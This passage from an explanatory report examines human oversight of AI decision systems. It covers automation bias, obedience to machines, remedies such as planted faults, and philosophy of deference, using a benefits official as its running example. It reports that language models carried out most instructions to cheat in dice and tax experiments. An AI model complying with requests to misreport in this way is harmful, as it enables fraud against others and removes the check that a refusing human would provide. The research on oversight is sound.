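People in organisations also give machines orders, and this may change what they are willing to ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had participants report ten die rolls and paid them one cent per point reported, so anyone who rolled a two could claim a six and earn four extra cents. Some participants reported their own rolls, while others left the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways.

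| How participants reported their rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each face of the die | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same figures. The researchers argue that people are reluctant to cheat because they dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that vague instructions reduce this reluctance. For example, someone can turn a dial towards profit without having to ask for a lie.

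The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A participant who wrote a rule for each face had to state the lie explicitly, yet honesty fell from 95% to 75%, which the researchers had not expected. Perhaps having something else make the false report is a relief in itself. The researchers asked participants about their moral emotions but could not draw a clear conclusion from the answers. The 15% figure looks worse than it is because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a single notch towards profit counted as partial cheating. But the overall pattern held when the researchers measured the size of the reported rolls instead.

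The form of the instruction seems to have mattered more than whether a machine or a person received it. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines to cheat at dice about as often as they asked people. In a similar experiment on tax, participants wanted to declare 82.9% of their income when the agent was a machine and 85.0% when it was a person.

The bigger difference was in how often the agents obeyed. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 60% of them in the tax experiment and 95% in the dice experiment. Newer models may behave differently. The most effective remedy Köbis and colleagues tried was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each user's instructions. This is awkward in practice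 because someone has to foresee the particular kind of cheating and ban it.

Both results matter to the benefits agency. A director who would never tell a caseworker to deny valid claims might still give an AI system a savings target and not ask how the system meets it. A caseworker ordered to deny valid claims might refuse, and her refusal would act as a check even though checking isn't part of her job. The agency loses that check if it replaces her with a system that does as it is told.

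### Taking orders from a machine

Researchers know less about how responsible people feel when a machine gives the orders. Someone who obeys a manager can tell herself that the manager will answer for the result, but she can't say the same of a robot. She might therefore feel more responsible than she would under a person, or she might blame whoever put the robot in charge. The Manitoba sessions hint at the second reaction. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the researchers' remark that people may shift the role of authority from the robot to a person.

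*Whose Job Is It Anyway* describes a more direct attempt to measure responsibility, in which people did a sorting and assembly task with a robot as their subordinate, peer or supervisor. But it concerned responsibility for getting a job done, and someone who is content to let a robot finish the sorting may feel differently about hurting a person on its orders. The key-and-tone measure that Caspar used with human orders could be tried with orders from a machine.

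People also differ in how willing they are to obey AI. *When Humans Obey AI*, a preprint, presents a ten-item questionnaire, the Obedience to AI Scale, developed in six studies with 972 people. The scale measures whether people see AI as a legitimate authority and how far they defer to its instructions. High scorers tended to be less agreeable and less open to experience, and to think less critically when using AI. They also scored higher on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. In the last study, a chatbot built on GPT-4o acted as the experimenter and told participants to cheat at dice, and high scorers cheated more.

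That correlation does not show that they were obeying. People with Dark Triad traits may cheat more whether or not anyone tells them to, and an instruction from a chatbot gives them an excuse. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure how much the same kind of people cheat without an instruction and how much they cheat when a person gives the instruction.

### From the laboratory to the office

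There was always a human researcher behind the machine. In the first Manitoba study, a hidden operator in the next room controlled the Nao, and participants thought they were helping an engineering department test it. Some may have stayed for the engineers' sake. Geiskkovitch and colleagues found that the robot's perceived autonomy made no difference, which is some evidence that participants did not stay because of the operator. But even a fully autonomous robot would have been there because scientists had put it in charge.

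The experiments are still useful for predicting what happens in an office, because an AI system at work also has an organisation behind it. The official knows that her agency bought the system and expects her to use it. But the experiments are weak evidence that machines have authority of their own, because they do not show whether people would obey an AI system that gave orders its owners had not approved, or had forbidden.

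The sessions were also short, and most of what people did in them was harmless. The coins task lasted 20 seconds, and no robot session ran longer than 80 minutes. Someone who gives up $1.20 to follow a pointless rule may still refuse to sign away a disabled person's income. Suri and colleagues suggest that people might care more about who set a rule if it had moral consequences. Of the studies that compared orders from a machine with orders from a person, only the Polish one asked people to hurt somebody, and it had 40 participants.

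The studies are least useful as a guide to highly capable AI, because the machines in them could do little more than insist. Participants had no reason to think that a Nao knew more than they did about renaming files, and ChatGPT gave no reason for its rule. A more capable system could explain why the next step was necessary and answer objections. This might not produce more obedience, since Milgram's participants tended to walk out when the experimenter argued with them, but a better argument might have persuaded some of them to continue. Anyone the system convinced would be deferring to it and not merely obeying it. An official who has seen a system get hundreds of difficult claims right also has a reason to go along with it that none of these participants had.

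## How people fail to check a machine that is usually right

The benefits official may let the claims-reading system's mistakes through simply because it makes so few of them, even on an ordinary day when she faces no order to sign and no argument from the system. Automation bias covers two such failures. In an error of omission, the checker misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, she follows the machine's wrong advice despite having other information that contradicts it.

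An official makes an error of omission if the reviewing system passes a decision that rests on a misread earnings record and she never opens the file. She makes an error of commission if the system reports that a claimant has an undeclared job and she refuses the claim despite a letter in the file showing that the job has ended. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who tested professional pilots, traced both errors to people using the machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. The two errors still need separate treatment, because a remedy for one may not help with the other.

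### The flight simulator

Much of the later research stems from an experiment that the psychologist Linda Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. She had 80 students use a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick, which took most of their attention, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had a computerised aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

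Over eight flights and 100 events, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, though the correct reading was on the same screen each time. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

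Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who worked alone. An employer who looked only at the total would call the aid a success and have no reason to examine the 12 events on which it made people less accurate.

The students in Skitka's study followed the aid even though they thought it was fallible. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. A checker who says she doesn't fully trust a system may therefore still rely on it heavily. The students who made the most errors tended to agree that the aid had let them hand over responsibility. Those who believed it had often given wrong instructions made fewer errors, but Skitka asked them afterwards, so they may have believed this because they had noticed its mistakes.

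Professional pilots did no better in a related test. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

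### Other tasks and rare faults

Skitka's students also had a joystick to manage, which probably made them worse at checking the machine. In a 1993 experiment, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people monitor an automated system while doing two other tasks by hand. They often missed its failures if it had been consistently reliable, but caught them well when monitoring was their only job. Most overseers have other work, such as answering the telephone or drafting letters, which makes failures harder for them to catch.

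Even without distractions, an overseer may have very few errors to find. Suppose that one decision in 200 is wrong and an official reviews 100 a day. On average she sees one wrong decision every two days, and on about six days in ten she sees none. At three minutes per file, she works an average of ten hours for each mistake she sees, and she still has to recognise it.

Most of her suspicions will also be mistaken. If her false-alarm rate is only 2%, she will question about four sound decisions in the time it takes one real mistake to arrive. Even if she catches every mistake, four out of five of her objections will be wrong, and the colleagues who have to answer them will notice. (Whether her overrides would improve the decisions is a further question, which depends on how her judgement compares with the system's.)

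People who rarely find what they are looking for learn to give up the search sooner. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published in 2005, volunteers searched for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

The mistakes an official misses then distort her view of the system, because she can only count the ones she catches:

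fault rate she sees = true fault rate × her detection rate

If a reviewer catches 40% of a system's mistakes, a system that is wrong once in 200 decisions will seem to her to be wrong once in 500. If she therefore reads faster and her detection rate falls to 20%, it will seem to be wrong once in 1,000, and she will seem to have more reason to trust it even though it has not improved.

This spiral is inferred rather than observed in experiments, because it would take months to develop and most experiments last an hour or two. Some findings fit it. The testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found more automation bias when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Noticeable failures keep people checking, though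 nobody would choose a less accurate aid for that reason.

### Wrong advice in medicine

Doctors are a good test of automation bias because they have years of training in making the same judgements as the machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

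| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the grades right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions did not come from a real AI system, and they were wrong in 30% of cases, which no hospital would accept. Errors that frequent should have made the radiologists wary, so the result is more worrying.

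Another mammography experiment, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, studied errors of omission and tracked where radiologists looked. When the AI wrongly reported no cancer, the median share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that at least some of them missed a tumour because they hadn't looked at it long enough to recognise it, not because they recognised it and then deferred to the AI.

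Newer trials use large language models, which can produce a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half the doctors.

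Doctors offered sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The errors were in only three of the six cases, so if they did no harm to the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of doctors in each group chose to consult the advice.

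The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an earlier simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below the unaided level, and right advice made a correct decision far more likely.

### Studies that found little bias, or the opposite

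Automation bias is not universal. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. (The count of nine is approximate, because the list includes one study twice and the breakdown adds up to ten.) Five of the studies that found the bias used online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own jobs, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the reported bias may come from people who had no incentive to check.

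*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a similar result from a large trial. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, about one in 44, and the researchers counted only 12 in which adopting its error made a pathologist's reading worse. They were testing their own system, and in some of the 120 cases the pathologist may have been wrong even without the AI. Still, this error rate is much closer to real use than three wrong recommendations in six.

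Lack of incentive cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologists and the doctors in Pakistan were experts too. They had no real patients, which may have made them less careful, but their judgements were also slow to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when an answer is harder to confirm independently. A pathologist can check by looking at the slide again, but a doctor with six written cases and 75 minutes has to work through the whole diagnosis a second time.

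Kahn and colleagues compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, matched for age and university attendance. Participants had a few seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from what they were told was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the advice against the picture, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets in 3.9%. These rates include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 18.2% and 8.3%.

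The three researchers suggest that the cadets' training may explain the difference. But they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people gained experience with AI in between. The public also had more reason to take advice, since they got only 52% of the practice rounds right, about what guessing would produce, while the cadets got 77%. The researchers still found a gap after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

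They also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. By their count, the public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%, far higher rates than for automation bias. These figures are probably much too high. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice, so the count seems to include trials in which cadets kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

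*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a study of skin doctors, gives better evidence of under-reliance. In it, 46 physicians answered questions alone, read an AI system's answer with its sources, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 171 cases the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the physician failed to take the AI's advice in 61 of them. In another 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the physician gave up the correct answer in 17. Each failure happened in a little over a third of the cases where it was possible, but physicians missed good advice more often than they took bad advice because the AI was usually right.

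Whether people lean toward trusting or distrusting a machine may depend on which of its mistakes they notice. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. An official who catches a glaring mistake in her first week may distrust the system for months, while one who misses a dozen subtle mistakes has no such reason to distrust it. Both reactions can occur in the same office, or in the same person on different days.

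Relying too little on a machine can be just as dangerous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of Iran Air Flight 655, which the American warship *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own judgement instead.

### Losing the skill to check

The experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. If working with AI erodes that experience, it will also weaken the best protection against the AI's mistakes. Bainbridge predicted this for industrial operators in 1983, and a 2025 Polish study offered some of the first evidence from medicine.

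Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI in some colonoscopies to highlight possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies that the same experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

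The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the fall, though a drop of a fifth within three months would be alarming if it did. Nobody randomly assigned patients to a procedure with or without AI, so the patients examined without it after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. The doctors' workload may have changed too. The doctors may also have lost a habit more than a skill. Someone used to a green box around each suspicious spot may search less actively without one, and could perhaps recover with a little practice.

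The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, but a doctor who searches less thoroughly is a worse check on the AI whatever the reason. The study also cannot show whether younger doctors who have always worked with AI develop the skill at all, because it compared the same doctors before and after AI was introduced.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

An obvious remedy is to have the checker commit to a judgment before she sees the machine's. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view, and that forming a view first can help them use the advice better and decide more accurately.

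Answering before seeing the AI's advice only partly solves the problem. The dermatologists in the study by Chanda and colleagues all answered first, and still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts first judged for themselves whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate. They changed their answer on the AI's advice in only 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

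Whether people consult an AI before or after forming their own opinion may matter less than one would expect. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, in either order.

Deciding first also leaves a record of what the official thought before she saw the system's answer, so the office can later work out how often each was right when they disagreed. But she then has to do all the work that the system was meant to save. A reasonable compromise would be for her to decide a small random sample of files unaided, perhaps five in every 100, which would also keep her in practice.

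### Explanations

Study results are discouraging for the many designers who hope a system will be easier to check if it gives its reasons. *AI Consilium* describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw the model's reasoning were misled by its biased answers just as they had been without it, though the estimates are extremely imprecise.

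The skin doctors' responses to the AI's sources suggest why. Chanda and colleagues asked them whether each cited source supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and no source seemed to support it, the doctors kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support the AI, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23.

The doctors had reason to trust answers that a source seemed to support. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought that a source supported the AI's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. In a few cases a supporting citation misled them, and it was then that they most needed their own judgement. The comparison is limited because the researchers could not assign perceived support at random. Some doctors may have accepted the answer first and then read the source more generously.

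Explanations are therefore most useful when they make a mistake easy to see. The official can verify "The earnings record on page 4 shows £310 a week" in ten seconds. A paragraph on why the claimant's condition probably allows light work gives her nothing to verify and may only make the decision sound better considered.

### Training and warnings

In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. She told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions, and another that they must. She told a third group that they must verify, and also explained errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

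Only the lesson about the two errors made a difference. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. The lesson did not reduce errors of omission. This makes sense, because when the aid fails to mention an event, there is no instruction to be suspicious of.

Neither the order to verify nor the on-screen reminder had any detectable effect. Adding "please check carefully" to every screen in an office probably does little except create a record that people were told to check. Working with a partner did not help either, although the second student in each of Skitka's pairs also had multiplication problems to solve. Two people can easily both miss a problem if each expects the machine or the other person to notice it.

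Longer training is not enough, since the doctors in Pakistan were still susceptible to planted errors after 20 hours of it. They might have done worse without the training, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The European Union's AI Act expects people who oversee high-risk systems to stay aware of automation bias. It relies on the kind of knowledge that helped Skitka's students with one type of error but not the other.

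A warning about the particular case may help more than a general lesson. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians, all trained in AI, assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

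This is one of the more promising results, but the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which of them helped. Physicians could also defer to the light itself. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician will see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and may check the diagnosis less carefully than without the light.

### Holding people to account

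Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, and found that it made no significant difference, although it should have helped if people relax because they feel that the machine is responsible. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But that may only be because conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check.

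In a later experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick varied what students had to justify. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have this effect.

Holding staff to account can therefore make their checking worse. An official who has to explain every delay, but never a wrong signature, will learn to sign quickly. Her managers can hold her to account for accuracy only if they know how often she is wrong, and they will seldom find out when she makes one mistake in 200 decisions. If they react only when a mistake becomes a scandal, they will punish unlucky officials as much as careless ones.

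### Planted faults

Airports face a similar problem with baggage screening, where real bombs are so rare that most screeners will never see one. Software called threat image projection inserts pictures of weapons and explosives into the X-rays of ordinary bags, and screeners learn immediately whether they spotted or missed each one. The airport can then keep measuring each screener's detection rate, which it could not do with real threats alone.

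With two planted mistakes a day among her 100 files, the official would meet a wrong decision about once in 40 files instead of once in 200. Over 60 working days she would see 120 planted mistakes. If she caught 72, her managers could estimate her detection rate at 60%, give or take about nine percentage points. She would also find out about the 48 she missed. No other remedy shows her the mistakes she missed, so this is the only one that breaks the spiral in which missed mistakes make a system look better than it is.

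Laboratory work gives this idea some support. In a 2007 follow-up to the search experiment, Wolfe and colleagues found that most of their attempts to reduce misses failed, but interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback did help. The benefit carried over to the periods when targets were rare. However, people had mostly become readier to report a target, so they also raised more false alarms. In a benefits office, more false alarms would delay more people with sound claims, so the managers would have to track the false-alarm rate alongside the detection rate.

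Planted mistakes have practical drawbacks. Someone has to write them, keep them from looking artificial and make sure none takes legal effect. Staff may resent them as a trap, particularly if the results affect their pay, though economists have proposed paying monitors for the planted faults they find. The most serious limitation is that people can only plant mistakes they have thought of. If nobody in the agency knows about the misread clinic certificates, no planted file will imitate them, and an official who catches every planted mistake may still sign those refusals.

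## When it is reasonable to defer to a better judge

An official who follows a system on every claim will adopt all its mistakes, but she may still be right more often than if she used her own judgement. Suppose again that the system is right on 96 claims in 100 and she is right on 90, and that their mistakes are independent. If she always follows the system, she will be right on 96. If she follows her own judgement in a random half of their disagreements, she will be right on only 93. Philosophers have used this arithmetic to argue for deference in general, but they disagree about how widely the argument applies.

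### Raz's argument

Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asked what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, was that an authority must serve the people it directs. It has authority over someone if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by weighing those reasons herself. A walker on a glacier wants to avoid crevasses, and she will avoid more of them by stepping where her guide tells her. The guide should also base his directions on her reasons, such as her safety, and not on his wish to get home early. Raz limited the argument to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself, so it probably doesn't apply to choosing a spouse.

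In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Adriana Placani criticises the account over a further condition, that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. This condition is hard for the benefits official to meet because most of what she knows about the system's accuracy comes from her agency and the company that sold it.

Raz also claimed that a directive replaces the reasons it was based on. If the walker thinks the snow on the left looks firmer, she should not weigh that against the guide's instruction to go right, since he has already considered how firm the snow is. To support this, Raz imagined someone who makes up her own mind first and then gives the authority's view some extra weight. She makes mistakes at the authority's rate when the extra weight changes her answer, but at her own higher rate when she still contradicts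 the authority. She can therefore match the authority only by following it every time.

Raz's argument depends heavily on his condition that the person deciding whether to defer has no other relevant information. Someone who contradicts an authority only when she has unusually good grounds may be right more often in those cases than she is on average.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended the argument from action to belief in a 2012 book. On her view, called preemptionism, an expert's belief should replace a layperson's own reasons on the question rather than be added to them. The layperson still knows her own reasons, as a driver at a red light knows she is in a hurry, but she does not use them to decide. According to *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense, so an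 accurate claims system could easily qualify.

Zagzebski also cited experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest. People asked to predict the next flash tend to say green about 75% of the time, so they are right 62.5% of the time. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time.

### Objections to replacing one's own reasons

Jennifer Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, objects that someone who has set aside all her own reasons has no way to recognise an absurd instruction. Zagzebski had considered a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. She answered that the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority, because she trusts her own belief about the pills more than she trusts the doctor. Lackey points out that the patient can only reach that conclusion by comparing the prescription with what she already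 knows, which is the weighing of evidence that preemption was supposed to replace.

Preemptionists have a partial reply. In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) reports the philosopher Thomas Grundmann's argument that laypeople can test an authority using reasons from outside its field. They may notice, for example, that other authorities disagree or that the argument contains a logical mistake. An official who finds that a medical assessment adds up a claimant's working hours wrongly could reject it without questioning any of the medicine.

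These tests can fail when everyone around a person shares the same error. In Lackey's example, someone raised among white supremacists may sincerely judge that the group's leaders are her best guide to the truth. Jäger answers that an authority must actually be better placed to know, so the leaders never were authorities. This fixes the definition but, as he acknowledges, does not help people who have mistaken someone for an authority.

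A real authority may also lack information that the layperson has. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot worked out that he should begin a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him. The instructor knew the route by heart, but he may not have known why his pupil had chosen the higher altitude.

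Preemptionists worry that a layperson who keeps her own reasons will count them twice, because the authority has often already considered them. Jäger doubts that anyone can make this objection work. It seems sound, though, when an official knows that an AI system has read a letter correctly and then treats the same letter as a further reason to agree with the system. The objection does not apply to information that the claimant gave her by telephone and that she never entered in the file.

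Lackey also attacks the argument from track records. Someone who weighs an expert's word against her own reasons, but gives it so much weight that she always follows it, will give the same answers as someone who lets it replace her reasons. Their track records will be identical, so the argument cannot show that replacing reasons is better than weighing them. Lackey adds that some policies would do better than always following the expert, such as following the expert except when one knows the expert is wrong.

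She is right that this policy would improve the record, but nobody can follow it as stated, because people who are mistaken often think they know. A usable version would make the exception "when I feel sure", and whether that helps depends on how often the person feels sure and is wrong. Augusto Kern Hexsel defends a narrower form of preemption, which allows rational disagreement with an authority in a limited range of cases. Once both sides allow exceptions, the practical question is how many to make.

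### Testimony as evidence

Lackey proposes instead that we treat experts as advisers whose testimony is always one piece of evidence among others. Philosophers call this a total evidence view. Jurors already treat expert witnesses this way, since they hear experts from both sides and have to reach their own verdict.

An adviser also has to be able to answer questions. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who relies on a competent colleague's passing remark when she tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer. Matilda may know the diagnosis is right, but she has not seen the test results and could not explain them. Lackey thinks she is therefore not in a position to assert the diagnosis as an expert. An official who signs a refusal because the system recommended it is in much the same position when the claimant calls to ask why.

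Lange applies the debate to AI and argues that the usual objections to preemption become stronger. A human expert may hesitate or contradict herself, which warns others to be careful, while many AI systems give no such signs. (This applies less to language models, which can express doubt and give reasons, though the reasons they give may not be what produced the answer.) Lange's own rule is to defer by default to a system of proven reliability, but to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

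- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In the last case, Lange suggests the user could give the system the missing information and ask again, which is easier than overruling it and often more sensible. He accepts that few current systems would meet his standard for deference.

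In practice his rule is close to a moderate form of preemption, because the user follows the system unless she has a specific reason not to. The rule does not specify how strong that reason must be. In almost any file, an official who looks hard enough can find a detail that the system might have overlooked, and if she declines to defer each time, she will be back to deciding the claims herself. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) asks what duties people still have towards better judges if they reject preemption. The condition for a useful override, worked out below, gives part of an answer.

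 The condition for a useful override, worked out below, gives part of an answer.

### How a novice can choose between experts

The official also has to decide which judge to trust when the system and a medical assessor disagree. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two rival experts when she cannot use her own opinions on the subject. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and past success.

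A novice usually cannot tell whether an expert's technical premises are true. She can still notice when one of two experts answers every objection and the other never manages to, and Goldman accepts this as a modest sign that the first has greater expertise. AI researchers have based an oversight method, debate between AI systems, on a similar hope. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are, and the warning applies equally to a language model that writes fluently about everything.

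Evidence of bias is often easier to obtain. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. For the same reason, an agency should be careful with accuracy figures from the company selling the system.

Counting experts is less reliable than it looks. Suppose that an expert endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Her endorsement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by nine. The endorsement of a second, equally good expert, Y, who agrees with the first expert, X, multiplies the odds again by

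P(Y agrees | X endorses, claim true) / P(Y agrees | X endorses, claim false).

If Y's mistakes are independent of X's, this ratio is also nine, and the two endorsements together multiply the odds by 81. If Y copies X, the ratio is one and the second endorsement adds nothing. The same holds if Y copies X 80% of the time, provided she does so equally often for true and false claims. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes Goldman's general principle and says that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A copyist's agreement might carry some information if, for instance, she chose to copy X because X is usually right. But an agency that buys a second AI reviewer built on the same model as the first should not assume that the second endorsement multiplies the odds by another nine.

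Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice cannot work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether one occurs. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right has shown expertise that even a novice can recognise. Some of a claims system's outputs can be checked in this way, such as a prediction that a claimant will be back at work within a year. Others, such as a finding that she is fit for light work, may never be clearly tested, and appeals test only the decisions that people contest.

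### When an override helps

Once an agency has some idea of how accurate a system is, it can work out when an official should overrule it. Take a yes-or-no question on which the system is right with probability p. The official rejects a share h of its wrong outputs (her detection rate) and a share f of its right ones (her false-alarm rate). Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong output always produces the right one, and rejecting a right output always produces a mistake. The accuracy of the final decisions is

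p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h = p + (1 − p)h − pf.

Overriding therefore raises accuracy only if

(1 − p)h > pf, or equivalently h/f > p/(1 − p).

Suppose the system is right 95% of the time, and the official rejects 60% of its wrong outputs and 5% of its right ones. In 100 decisions she corrects 3 of the 5 mistakes but spoils 4.75 of the 95 correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 95% to 93.25%. She rejects wrong outputs at 12 times the rate she rejects right ones, but her overrides would raise accuracy only if that ratio were above 19.

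The requirement rises steeply as the system improves.

| System's accuracy | h/f must exceed | Highest tolerable false-alarm rate if h = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 15% |
| 90% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 95% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.61% |
| 99.5% | 199 | 0.30% |

The same official would have raised the accuracy of a system that was right 90% of the time to 91.5%. If the agency upgrades its software, she can start to hinder the system instead of helping it, even though she hasn't changed.

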